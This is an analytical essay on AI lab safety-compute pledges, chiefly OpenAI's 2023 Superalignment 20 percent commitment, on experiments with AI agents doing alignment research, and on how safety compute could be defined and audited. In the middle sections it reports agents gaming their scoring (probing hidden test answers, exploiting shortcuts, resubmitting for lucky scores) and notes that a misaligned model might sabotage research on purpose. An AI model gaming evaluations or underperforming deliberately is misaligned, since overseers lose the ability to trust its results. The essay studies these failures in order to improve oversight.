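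Altman's version also dropped the words "secured to date", which makes the pledge sound far larger. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reported it as at least 20 percent of the company's computing resources. The senators had left out the same words in their question, so Kwon could answer yes to a larger pledge than OpenAI had made.

### How much compute the words promise

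Suppose a lab has 100 units of compute in the first year, 200 in the second, 400 in the third and 800 in the fourth, and uses all of it. Over four years it uses 1,500 units.

If the lab gives safety 20 percent of the first year's fleet every year, safety gets 20 units a year, or 80 in total, which is 5.3 percent of all the compute the lab uses. If it gives 5 percent of the first year's fleet every year, safety gets 20 units in total, or 1.3 percent. If it gives 20 percent of whatever fleet it has at the time, safety gets 300 units, or 20 percent.

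The late schedule that Kahn's source described could give safety 2 units a year for three years and 14 in the fourth. That also adds up to 1.3 percent, but for three years nobody could tell whether the lab was following the schedule or ignoring it. In its first year, such a schedule would have provided about the 1 to 2 percent that the New Yorker reported.

The doubling in this example is illustrative, and OpenAI's compute grew much faster. Sarah Friar, the company's finance chief, puts it at 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025 in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026). These figures measure electrical power, and newer chips do more with each watt. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) converts them to about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, or roughly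 fourfold growth a year. The estimates are uncertain. Epoch AI's second method, based on cloud spending, gives about 500,000 for the end of 2024 and implies that the fleet only tripled in 2025.

The table shows safety's share of all compute used over four years, if each growth rate lasted the whole time.

| Reading of the pledge | Fleet doubles each year (illustrative) | Fleet triples | Fleet quadruples |
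|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the first year's fleet, every year | 5.3% | 2.0% | 0.9% |
| 5% of the first year's fleet, every year | 1.3% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 20% of the current fleet, every year | 20% | 20% | 20% |

If OpenAI's compute grows fourfold each year, the largest interpretation of the pledge requires 85 times as much compute as the smallest. Even the middle interpretation, 20 percent of the 2023 fleet every year, comes to less than 1 percent of OpenAI's total compute over the four years. That is well below the roughly 4 percent that Anthropic seems to devote to safety without having made a pledge.

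The word "secured" adds to the uncertainty, because labs contract for compute long before they can use it. Friar writes that securing compute "requires commitments made years in advance". If the pledge covered only chips running in July 2023, the base for the 20 percent was probably under 100,000 H100-equivalents. If it also covered contracted capacity, and that capacity included everything OpenAI was running by the end of 2024, the base was about four times as large.

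The team reportedly received 1 to 2 percent of OpenAI's compute. If that means a share of all the compute OpenAI used during the team's ten months, and the fleet was already growing fourfold a year, then the average fleet in that period was nearly twice the size of the July 2023 fleet. The team was therefore getting the equivalent of 2 to 4 percent of the July 2023 fleet. This is less than even a steady 5 percent a year, though perhaps not by much, and other teams' alignment work might have made up the difference.

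### Whether OpenAI kept it

The four years run until July 2027, so OpenAI hasn't yet missed the deadline in the longer version of the pledge, and it could now meet it easily. If the base was 100,000 H100-equivalents, 5 percent of that each year for four years comes to 20,000 H100-equivalents running for one year. OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could supply that in a little over four days, or the total for 20 percent a year in about 17 days.

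The broad definition makes the pledge even easier to meet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring the company's models during training and research adds roughly 20 percent to the inference compute being monitored. The match with the 2023 figure is a coincidence. If monitoring counts as a safety effort, it might cover the entire pledge without anyone running an alignment experiment. OpenAI has probably kept the promise as Kwon described it, or will have by July 2027. It almost certainly didn't keep the promise in the announcement's opening paragraph, because it dissolved the team long before giving it 20 percent of the company's compute, however that is measured.

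Later evidence hasn't settled whether OpenAI kept the pledge. In the spring of 2026, a federal jury in California heard a lawsuit by Elon Musk, another OpenAI co-founder, who claimed that the company had abandoned its charitable mission. The Jamaica Gleaner (2026) reported that the judge told the lawyers the case was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence". Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee, testified about the Superalignment team, but the account in The Mendocino Voice (2026) doesn't mention the 20 percent. Campbell also recalled hearing at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would disband the team, which conflicts with the reports from May 2024. The jury sided with OpenAI, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026).

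OpenAI's recent statements don't give a share either. In the August 2026 post on pacing, it says it will "invest aggressively" in alignment research. *Research acceleration* (2026), published that September, has detailed figures on how researchers use agents and how training compute moved between models, but none for safety's share.

### The defects, and how people could have noticed them

Nobody outside OpenAI could convert the 20 percent into a number of chips, because the company had given no total, unit or list of contracts. This was the most obvious sign of trouble with the base of the percentage. A promise of, say, 20,000 H100-equivalents would have been much clearer and would have stopped the company from counting an old chip as equal to a new one. The differing descriptions that Leike, 80,000 Hours and the South China Morning Post gave in 2023 were another warning.

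The pledge set an end date but no interim amounts. This should have become clear inside OpenAI at the first quarterly budget after the announcement, when the team could not work out how much compute the pledge entitled it to that quarter. Providing most of the compute late in the period may even have been sensible, given the plan to build an automated researcher first. But unless OpenAI wrote that schedule down in advance, nobody could distinguish it from a refusal to provide the compute.

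The pledge's end date was also a guess about when the compute would matter. In September 2026 OpenAI said that it had an automated "research intern" and was making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If it meets that date, the pledge will run out eight months before the arrival of the system that was supposed to use most of the compute. The pledge had a deadline but no trigger tied to what AI could do, which was a warning sign in 2023.

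The two versions of the pledge in the announcement also named different recipients. A pledge to one team can lose its recipient in a reorganisation, and OpenAI reorganises often. In August 2026, TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relayed a report that the company had broken up its Preparedness team, which OpenAI denies. A pledge to "many teams" survives such changes, but no team knows how much compute it is owed. It would have been safer to reserve the compute for a kind of work and name one person responsible for getting it used. When Sutskever stopped coming to work in November 2023, nobody with similar influence took over arguing for the compute, and the remaining team members could see that at once.

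OpenAI never defined which computing jobs counted as work on superintelligence alignment. Its announcement listed reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers steer a model's training, among current alignment techniques. The same technique makes ChatGPT pleasant to use, and OpenAI did not say in the post whether training the next ChatGPT would count towards the 20 percent.

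OpenAI promised to share its research and more of its roadmap, but it never promised to publish how much compute it had used. By the end of 2023 it had published no figure and set no date for doing so. The information came from people who risked their equity by talking. Collecting such figures is feasible. *Research acceleration* reports that in one week of August 2026, after new security restrictions, the chips assigned to one class of models fell by 59.2 percent while those assigned to others rose by 17.2 percent. A company that can measure this could also measure the share of compute that goes to safety, although outsiders would still need a way to audit the result.

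Finally, OpenAI faced no consequences if it fell short. The executives who owed the team its compute also decided on its requests, and the announcement named no one the team could appeal to. The clearest sign of a shortfall was the first flex request they refused while the team was far below 20 percent. Even without a contract or a law behind the pledge, a rule requiring them to send the board written reasons for any such refusal would have put the shortfall on record in 2023.

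## What alignment research can do with more agents and compute

OpenAI planned to spend much of the compute it pledged in 2023 on an AI system that would do alignment research, and most later proposals for compute commitments also assume that AI systems will do this research. If agents are bad at this work, or if nobody can tell whether they have done it well, a lab could fully keep its commitment and still get little alignment research from it.

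### The plan to automate alignment research

Jan Leike explained OpenAI's version of the plan on AXRP in 2023. He has since moved to Anthropic, and he set out a newer version in *Alignment is not solved* in January 2026. He thinks aligning a superintelligence directly may be extremely difficult, but that people only need to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it well. That model can then work on aligning superintelligence. Because it would be only about as capable as they are, they could still read and understand its work.

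Leike expects this to come from many small improvements to existing models. By the end of 2025, Claude was writing almost all the research code and reading most of the test transcripts. In an informal poll around that time, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10 to 25 percent of their staff to keep their AI assistants.

Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* gives the main argument for automating this work. If humans could align a superintelligence without help, they could also build a trustworthy human-level alignment researcher, because that is no harder, and then use its help with the rest. If they couldn't align a superintelligence alone, they might still be able to build the human-level researcher. Automation is therefore at least as likely to succeed, and it is probably much faster. Speed matters in a takeoff because AI labour would be accelerating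 capabilities research, while safety research would otherwise depend on a small number of slow humans.

The plan needs a period in which AI is good enough to transform safety research but not yet too powerful to control. Ajeya Cotra told 80,000 Hours that this period must last at least roughly six months. It might not exist, for example if the first AI systems to excel at AI research were bad at everything else. But Cotra thinks the plan is most likely to fail because labs don't move enough of their AI labour to safety. A lab with the equivalent of 100,000 very capable researchers might have only 100 of them working on safety, or 0.1 percent, compared with the 6 percent of R&D compute that Anthropic reported for July 2026. Cotra would like labs to raise safety's share of agent compute steadily as models improve, since large companies rarely manage sudden changes.

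### Which work needs chips, agents or people

Carlsmith separates empirical alignment research, which experiments can test, from conceptual research, which people check mainly by thinking about it. Agents should be better at empirical research. Cotra predicts something similar, because developers can easily train AI on tasks where success is visible quickly.

| Kind of work | What uses experiment compute | What agents can do | Where human judgment matters most |
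|---|---|---|---|
| Training experiments | Training many versions of a model and testing each one | Propose methods, write the code, run and compare the results | Choosing tests that represent the real problem |
| Evaluations | Running a model through many long scenarios | Invent scenarios, play the user, read and score transcripts | Deciding whether good behaviour in tests predicts good behaviour elsewhere |
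| Interpretability (studying a model's internal workings) | Running a model and recording its internal activity, usually cheaper than training it | Build measuring tools and sort through the results | Deciding whether a pattern means what it seems to mean |
| Theory | Very little | Suggest arguments, and write proofs where the problem is precise | Deciding whether an argument is sound and applies to real systems |

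Labs don't publish compute figures for each kind of work, so the second column is a rough judgment.

Leike points out that researchers have already made a lot of alignment work measurable. In automated auditing, for instance, one AI agent tempts a model to misbehave and another scores the model's behaviour. But even measurable tasks contain many small judgment calls. An agent that tests a model for bad behaviour, for example, has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build a realistic setting and how to interpret an ambiguous transcript (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026, *Automated alignment is harder than you think*).

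### Nine agents on one problem

In the best-known test of the plan, Claude agents closed 97 percent of a performance gap, compared with 23 percent for two humans. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues ran nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 in parallel for five days. The agents had to train an open model with 4 billion parameters to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer, using only unreliable labels from an open model with half a billion parameters. Because both models were small, each training run took less than two hours. The agents worked separately but shared code and findings on a forum, and they could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked.

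The human baseline was fairly modest. Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four existing methods. If they worked eight-hour days, the agents worked about seven times as many hours.

The humans helped the agents by giving each one a different, deliberately vague direction to start from. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still scored almost three times as high as the humans. The agents did worse when the researchers prescribed a fixed sequence of steps than when the agents planned their own work, because they stopped running quick, small tests before committing to large ones.

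The agents' methods carried over unevenly to other tasks. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method closed 94 percent of the gap on maths problems and 47 percent on coding. The second-best closed 75 percent on maths but made coding worse. The team also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production systems, but it raised the score by only half a point, which could have been noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that closed 78 percent of the original gap, so the method behind the 97 percent result may never have been tested in production.

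The agents also cheated. On maths, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, and used that answer instead of learning from the weaker model. On coding, where the task was to predict whether a program worked, agents ran the program. Some worked out hidden test answers by changing one prediction at a time and seeing how the score changed. Wen and colleagues hadn't predicted any of this, and when they patched the system, the agents found new ways around it. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught. The researchers conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from having and testing ideas to designing tests that agents can't game.

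### Ten alignment failures and 28 human researchers

A larger experiment followed in August. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested AI agents on ten known problems, including deception, flattery of users and obedience to malicious instructions hidden in data. For each problem, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents had up to 48 hours to find a way to train it out of a small open model. Each attempt got about 30 minutes on one Nvidia H200 chip.

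The rules were stricter than in April. Agents could not copy good behaviour from a stronger model, and a method scored zero if it damaged the trained model's maths, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. Before each training run, the agent had to write a short paper describing its method. An AI monitor compared the paper with the code, so the agent couldn't invent a justification once it knew the result.

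In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the best methods closed 26 to 96 percent of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one. For all ten problems, the top method also improved the score on a test the agents had never seen. The gains held up on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers for ideas, paying them $150 an hour for up to eight hours. Their proposals covered seven of the ten problems. The agents beat the best human proposal on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. On deception, agents closed 85 percent of the gap, while six researchers averaged 20 percent. However, the researchers had to submit a single idea without seeing any results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck.

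It would be more accurate to say that 150 cheap attempts beat one careful guess. For a compute budget this is still an important result, because an agent cost only about $4 an hour to run. (The $22 an hour in the April experiment also included the cost of training the models, so the two figures don't show a fall in price.)

In an early trial closer to real use, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. It tried more than 50 datasets in about 60 hours. The best, with some 2,400 examples, raised the model's alignment score to 65 percent, against 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. The result is much more encouraging than the failed transfer to Sonnet 4. But the agent was optimising for the same audit that produced the final score, which covered only the ten chosen problems. Nobody tested whether the improvement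 would survive further training on other tasks.

Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human proposal and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well, so the human ideas did not help. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) seems to contradict this, because it found that humans still play a pivotal role in AI research, particularly in coming up with ideas. The results probably differ because the tasks did, and people seem to add most when they decide what to measure. Chen and colleagues gave their agents a set of benchmarks to improve on, while *Aligning Autoresearch* looked at the creation of benchmarks.

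That advantage may not last. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had gone in an unhelpful direction, and asked models what they would have done next. Claude Opus 4.5 made a better choice than the researcher 51 percent of the time. Five months later, Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time. Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, so the results don't show that models have better judgment overall, but the models are improving.

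### Results that are hard to check

Both experiments gave agents a score to improve. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, argue that no such score exists for the most important alignment question, which is how likely a new model is to be secretly pursuing goals of its own. A lab has to estimate this before releasing the model, but it can't safely find out by giving the model a chance to do serious harm. It has to combine indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and measurements of the model's internal activity, into one judgment.

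Suppose a lab runs five tests, each with a 10 percent chance of missing a dangerous model. If the tests are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 1 in 100,000. But suppose all five rely on the same assumption, and there is a 5 percent chance that the assumption is wrong and makes every test useless. Then the chance that all five miss the model is at least 1 in 20. With ten times the compute, the lab could run 50 tests that rely on that assumption, and the chance would still be at least 1 in 20.

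Human researchers share assumptions too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to be worse with agents. Copies of one model have the same blind spots. Developers also train models to produce work that human reviewers approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones reviewers don't notice. Agents can make mistakes that no human would think to look for, such as giving a file a name that reveals to a model that it is being tested.

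Leike answers that researchers can let agents try many things, pick out the most interesting results and have agents replicate them several times. This would catch lucky results, but it would do much less about shared errors if the same model did the replication. Jacob Pfau, one of Bowkis's co-authors, raised this problem in a comment on Leike's post. Using different models, or models from different labs, would help somewhat.

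Carlsmith replies more convincingly that most empirical alignment research looks like ordinary science, which people are reasonably good at evaluating. A lab could have agents do a huge amount of it and use the results to improve its methods for checking everything else. Bowkis and colleagues object that ordinary science corrects its mistakes through failed predictions, and that in alignment a failed prediction could mean that a dangerous model is already in use. Carlsmith's approach therefore seems strongest early in a takeoff, when a mistake would do limited damage, which is a reason to provide the compute early.

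A misaligned model might also do alignment research badly on purpose, so a lab can't judge the work only by how capable the agents are.

### How far human review limits progress

If humans have to do some fraction $h$ of the work at their usual speed, and agents do the rest $k$ times as fast, the whole project speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{h + (1-h)/k}$$

If humans do 10 percent of the work, agents that are ten times as fast speed up the project 5.3 times, and agents that are a hundred times as fast speed it up 9.2 times. The speedup can't exceed ten times, however many agents the lab uses. Beyond a certain point, a lab would gain more from hiring reviewers or improving their tools than from adding chips.

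Humans could end up doing only a small fraction of the work. Leike writes that decisions requiring research taste take up very little of the time spent on alignment research, and Wen and colleagues needed far less time to understand the agents' solutions than they would have needed to invent them. But the time needed for review grows with the agents' output. Agents in the August experiment produced 1,601 methods, which would take one person 40 working weeks to review at an hour each.

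People don't have to read all of the agents' work closely, because an AI monitor can look for cheating while they concentrate on the best results. Chen and colleagues' monitor found cheating in 2.4 percent of cases, mostly agents resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score. None of the reported results came from a method that cheated. But the agents weren't trying very hard to hide it. *Aligning Autoresearch* also found that current agents are not good enough at locating such hacks. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, by the Arcadia Impact alignment team, describes a run in which a researcher who knew the task well didn't notice that an agent had spent some of its time gaming the metric.

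Capabilities research has a review bottleneck as well. Anthropic expects people to become the limiting factor if they can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. But capabilities teams can probably automate more of their reviewing, because their benchmarks are clearer.

### Whether there are enough good ideas

Wen and colleagues say they have far more promising research directions than people to pursue them. If that's true across the field, agents have plenty to do. But the agents' own ideas are rather conventional. In the August experiment, 98 percent of the methods for reducing flattery used variations of one published technique. Scores kept rising over a run even though the number of different approaches stayed about the same or fell slightly, so refining a known method may be enough for problems like these.

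Agents can also produce more unusual ideas when asked. When Chen and colleagues had an AI judge reject any proposal that wasn't novel enough, the winning method for reducing power-seeking did much better in open-ended audits, but the winning method for reducing flattery did worse. In another of Arcadia Impact's runs, the agents reached the top score almost at once because of a mistake in the set-up. They spent the remaining time inventing their own measures and produced a correct and useful result.

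Alignment research seems to be limited more by a shortage of well-defined problems than by a shortage of ideas. Agents need a measurable score to work toward, and newly discovered or very rare failures have no benchmark. If a hundred agents worked on one benchmark, they would soon have only small gains left to find. A safety team that wants to use many more agents should start building tests well before the compute arrives.

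### Splitting a safety budget

If alignment research follows Greenblatt's formula for labour and experiment compute, ten times as many agents with the same experiment compute would produce about 3.5 times the progress, and increasing both tenfold would produce ten times the progress.

For example, a team with 100 units of compute might use 55 for agents and 45 for experiments. If it ran ten times as many agents without adding compute for experiments, it would need 595 units, almost six times its original budget, and would make 3.5 times as much progress. If it split the 595 units in the original proportions, it would make almost six times as much progress.

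The team would lose much of its progress only if the split between agents and experiments were very uneven. Compared with the best split, it would lose 5 percent with 70 units for agents and 30 for experiments, 13 percent with 30 and 70, and almost half with 10 and 90. The best split depends on the work, since theory needs few experiments and training research needs many. A commitment should therefore let the safety team move compute between agents and experiments.

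All of this depends on how easily labour can replace compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written $\sigma$. If compute becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to labour, a lab that wants the most research for its money will raise its ratio of compute to labour by $\sigma$ percent. A more general version of the formula is

$$\text{progress} \;\propto\; \left(0.55\,L^{\rho} + 0.45\,C^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

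where $L$ and $C$ are measured relative to their starting levels. As $\sigma$ approaches 1, this becomes Greenblatt's formula.

The two estimates mentioned earlier, based on data from four labs, differ widely. The basic version gives an elasticity of 2.58. The second version, which accounts for the growing size of the largest models, gives −0.10. This is effectively zero, which would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

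| Elasticity | Progress with 10× agents, same experiments | Progress with 10× both |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 (basic estimate) | 5.1× | 10× |
| 1 (Greenblatt's formula) | 3.5× | 10× |
| 0.5 (illustrative) | 2.0× | 10× |
| Near 0 (estimate allowing for model size) | About 1× | 10× |

The people who made the estimates lean towards the second version but rightly put little weight on it. They had to assume that the ratio of research compute to training compute was the same at every lab and never changed, based on a single press report about OpenAI. The data also cover AI research in general, and nobody seems to have made a similar estimate for alignment research. But a team that gets more of both inputs does equally well in every row of the table, which is the best argument for a commitment that covers both.

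Agents can do alignment research with little experiment compute if results from small models hold on larger ones. The evidence so far is mixed. The April method failed on Sonnet 4, but the August methods worked on models several times larger than the original ones. Chen and colleagues expect the need for compute to grow, because some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and researchers would have to run many tasks of that length to detect them reliably.

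Published experiments still use far less compute than a commitment might supply. Training for all 1,601 methods in the August experiment took about 800 chip-hours. Four percent of the compute that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could do that much work in under a minute (an H200 is about as fast as an H100). So these experiments show that agents can do useful alignment research with a small amount of compute, but they are weak evidence that a safety team could use several percent of a large lab's compute. To use that much, the team would need to run thousands of similar projects or, as seems more plausible and more useful, much bigger experiments on frontier models.

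### Compute for outside researchers

Researchers outside the labs have far less compute. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, runs a free cluster for safety research. Its page *CAIS Compute Cluster* lists ten machines with eight Nvidia A100s each, or 80 chips in all. (Its other page on the project, *Compute Cluster*, gives 256, so one of the two is presumably out of date.) An A100 is equivalent to about a third of an H100, so 80 of them are equivalent to roughly 27 H100s.

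| Source of compute | H100-equivalents | Multiple of the 80-chip cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety, 80 A100s | About 27 | 1 |
| Center for AI Safety, if 256 A100s | About 85 | 3 |
| 0.1% of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 | 1,740 | About 65 |
| 1% | 17,400 | About 650 |
| 4% | 69,600 | About 2,600 |

With 4 percent of OpenAI's compute, a safety team could do a year of the 80-chip cluster's work in about three and a half hours.

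Help also comes as credits. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers grants of up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, its model-training service, to people doing safety research on models with downloadable weights. A $50,000 grant is enough for a serious project on small models; the April experiment with nine agents cost $18,000. But Anthropic's safety compute, estimated earlier at roughly $400 million a quarter, would pay for about 8,000 such grants every quarter.

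Foundations could close some of the gap. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) spent more than 80 percent of its grant money on salaries, and might eventually spend most of it on AI systems to do the work. It might keep billions of dollars ready for the start of a takeoff. But it could only buy what the labs were willing to sell, and a lab short of compute might keep its best models for its own research.

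Outside researchers would probably get less done per chip than a lab's safety team, because they usually can't train or inspect the newest models. Their main advantage is independence. They can use different models and methods and have less reason to want a particular answer, so they are less likely to make the same mistakes as the lab. If a lab reserved 5 percent of its compute for safety and gave one-fiftieth of that to outsiders, its own team would hardly notice. At a lab of OpenAI's size, the outsiders would get about 65 times the compute of the 80-chip cluster.

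## Deciding what counts as safety compute

A lab can raise its safety percentage by giving more chips to safety researchers or by relabelling existing work as safety research. Relabelling doesn't require moving any chips, so anyone who drafts a commitment should expect it.

Dean and Larsen's hypothetical disclosure illustrates how much a lab's reported safety share can depend on what it counts. In it, non-capabilities research uses 4 percent of all compute, safeguard classifiers another 4 percent, and capabilities R&D 64 percent. The lab could count the first two as safety and report 8 percent, or report more by also counting some capabilities R&D, on the grounds that it makes models safer too.

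| What the lab counts as safety | Share of all compute |
|---|---|
| Non-capabilities research only | 4% |
| Non-capabilities research and classifiers | 8% |
| Both, plus one-eighth of capabilities R&D | 16% |
| Both, plus one-quarter of capabilities R&D | 24% |

The lab could raise the share of compute it counts as safety from 8 percent to 20 by relabeling less than a fifth of its capabilities R&D, without reallocating any compute.

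A lab might be able to count capabilities research as safety compute without lying. For example, training an agent to follow long instructions faithfully makes it both safer and easier to sell. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capabilities in this way (*How to pace the US frontier*, 2026).

### Classifying every job

The most direct approach is to sort a lab's computing jobs into categories and add up the chip-hours in each. Dean and Larsen want the lab to log every job, and then have AI classifiers and human reviewers decide which ones are capabilities work. Anything with a positive effect on capabilities goes in that category, even if it also helps safety. (Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, describes a similar report that separates AI R&D, safety R&D and serving customers.)

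Taken literally, "any positive effect" would leave almost nothing in the safety category, because an honest model is usually more useful, so the reviewers would need a threshold. Dean and Larsen admit they have no precise definition, but they think the exact line matters little as long as nobody can get large capability gains from compute labelled non-capabilities.

*How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) sets three requirements for a definition. First, restricting compute for the activities it covers should slow AI progress substantially. Second, this should hold even if labs adjust or reframe their work to escape the label. Third, reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to classify a given activity, even if they disagree about how useful it is for capabilities.

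Counting everything a lab does as a capabilities activity would meet all three requirements, but Westover and Sheffield prefer a narrower definition. It lets labs use their remaining compute to improve safety, and they also value outside access to models because it spreads power and information about what the models can do. Their exemptions therefore include "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development". They would consider dropping one or both of these if the exemptions prove too hard to judge.

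Two rules of thumb guide their definition. Doubtful cases count as capabilities, because it is much better to count harmless work as capabilities than to miss capabilities work. The classification of an activity hardly matters if it uses very little compute.

Both proposals are meant for a cap on capabilities research, and they would work less well for a safety floor because the safety category is much smaller. If reviewers wrongly labeled 5 percent of the capabilities R&D in the example as safety research, they would misclassify 3.2 percent of the lab's compute. The reported share for capabilities R&D would fall from 64 percent to about 61, a tolerable error. The reported share for safety research would rise from 4 percent to 7.2, and almost half of that would be capabilities work.

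The rule for doubtful cases, by contrast, can undercount safety research. If half of the lab's real safety research is doubtful, the lab gets credit for 2 percent instead of 4. This matters very little under a cap, but under a floor it gives the lab a strong reason to drop doubtful projects for ones that are easier to classify. The doubtful projects may well be the most valuable, since research on the newest models tends to resemble the work that improves them. A drafter could reduce this problem by letting labs ask for a ruling before they start a large project. The lab would still bear the burden of proof, but it wouldn't find out a year later that the work didn't count.

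It is sensible to ignore small jobs so that reviewers can focus on the big ones, but a small experiment can produce a valuable idea. Anthropic's August experiment used only about 800 chip-hours for training, and a lab could search for better training methods on the same scale without anyone noticing. The lab would still have to use the resulting idea in a large training run, which would count as capabilities compute but achieve more than expected for its chip-hours.

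The biggest weakness of classification is that the people who describe the jobs also want the chips. Dean and Larsen warn that a lab can misclassify capabilities compute without any explicit deception. A researcher whose project is half about safety, and who knows that the safety budget has spare capacity, will describe the safety half first. If a few hundred researchers do this, the safety category will come to include a lot of capabilities work.

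### Requiring labs to publish the work

The AI Futures Project thinks a regulator would find it very hard to separate safety research from capabilities research, because the lab knows so much more about the work than the regulator does. It instead suggests requiring labs to publish whatever they do with their safety compute, an idea inspired by the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger. Auditors would then mainly check that labs had published the work.

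Suppose one of three labs with similar models uses its safety compute to find a method that cuts the cost of training by 10 percent. Keeping the method secret would give it an advantage over the other two. If it has to publish, all three get the saving, but it alone has paid for the experiments. It would have done better to run them on its ordinary research compute and keep the results secret. The publication requirement therefore removes most of the reason to hide capabilities research in the safety budget, and outsiders can easily spot egregious violations.

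The strictest version would require labs to publish all code and all intermediate and final outputs. The AI Futures Project sees a serious drawback in this. A lab would be reluctant to use its production code and best algorithms in safety experiments if they were going to leak, so its safety team would work on something less like the real systems. This could matter a lot, given that one method Claude agents found on small models barely helped when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4.

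The AI Futures Project therefore suggests a looser version, in stages:

- The floor starts low, for example at 5 percent, so that little harm follows even if the lab effectively spends all of it on capabilities.
- By default the lab publishes the results of every job on safety compute, and all the code except for pre-approved exceptions, such as code that would reveal a model's architecture.
- Safety researchers can ask outside auditors for permission to withhold more, case by case. The auditors see the full records and have instructions to make sure that any capabilities progress gets published.
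- The government adjusts the rules until the work produces safety progress without too much capabilities progress, and then raises the floor, for example to 25 percent.

A lab could also meet the floor by donating compute to outside safety nonprofits. Since the lab wouldn't choose the projects, the main question would be which nonprofits qualify.

Starting with a small safety budget limits how much a lab can gain by misusing it. If a lab that uses 64 percent of its compute for capabilities secretly adds another 5 percentage points, it has 8 percent more compute for capabilities, and its research speeds up by 4 to 8 percent, depending on how much compute affects research speed. But the AI Futures Project eventually wants at least 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety, which would leave 5 percent for capabilities. A lab that misused the whole safety budget then would have six times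 as much compute for capabilities as the rule allows.

Publication also fails to deter some kinds of capabilities work. A lab could use safety compute to find the best settings for its own model and data, and publish them in full, without helping competitors much. The exception for code that reveals architecture makes this easier. A lab also knows its results before anyone else, and a head start of a few weeks is useful if the leading lab is less than a month ahead. A drafter should at least add a deadline for publication. Because agents can produce far more than people can read, the lab should also have to publish an index of each project's findings.

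The rule also doesn't stop accidental capabilities progress, and it spreads that progress to every lab, including those in other countries. The AI Futures Project considers this more acceptable under an international agreement, where it would have all AI research published. For a slowdown in the United States alone, it would limit the rule to safety research.

### Estimating capability spillover

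Capability spillover is progress in capabilities that results from work done as safety research. The AI Futures Project describes an alternative that it considers competitive with its publication rule. Under this alternative, the safety work stays inside the lab. Auditors check that the lab is using the compute for safety research, and they estimate how much the lab would gain by putting any capabilities insights from that research into its best models. The size of the floor then depends on how large the spillover is.

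One way to express spillover is as extra capabilities compute. If a lab uses $C$ for capabilities and $S$ for safety, and each unit of safety compute advances capabilities as much as $s$ units of capabilities compute, then

$$\text{effective capabilities compute} = C + sS$$

When the AI Futures Project modelled its own proposal, it assumed that 25 points of safety compute would have the same effect as 5 extra points of capabilities compute, or $s = 0.2$. Nobody seems to have measured the real figure.

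| Spillover rate $s$ | Effective capabilities compute in the invented disclosure (64% capabilities, 4% safety) | Effective capabilities compute under tight limits (5% capabilities, 25% safety) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 64.4% | 7.5% |
| 0.2 | 64.8% | 10% |
| 0.4 | 65.6% | 15% |

At current shares, spillover barely affects the pace of capabilities, so a lab that wants to double its safety research need not worry about it. Under tight limits, however, a spillover rate of 0.2 doubles the lab's effective capabilities compute, and an auditor who estimates 0.2 when the actual rate is 0.4 misses another 5 points.

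Spillover also affects whether a lab can sensibly promise a fixed share in advance. In Gan's model, a lab loses little by committing before anyone knows how well safety research will work, unless the safety work also advances capability.

Auditors could measure some spillover directly by training two small models, one with the new method and one without, and comparing how much compute each needs to reach the same score. Slower effects are much harder to estimate. Researchers worried about alignment, including Leike and Amodei, did much of the early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which later helped turn language models into products that hundreds of millions of people use. An auditor in 2017 would almost certainly have greatly underestimated this spillover.

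A drafter also has to decide what happens when the estimate is high. Lowering the floor would reduce the spillover but also the safety research. Another option is to count the spillover against the lab's capabilities allowance. At a rate of 0.2, five points of safety compute would use up one point of the allowance. The lab would then have a reason to choose safety projects with little spillover, but also to dispute every estimate with its auditors. At the same rate, 25 points of safety compute would use up the entire 5-point allowance.

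This approach lets safety researchers work on the newest models without giving away trade secrets, and auditors don't have to classify each project as entirely safety work or entirely something else. But it needs auditors who understand frontier research about as well as the people doing it, and there aren't many of those outside the labs.

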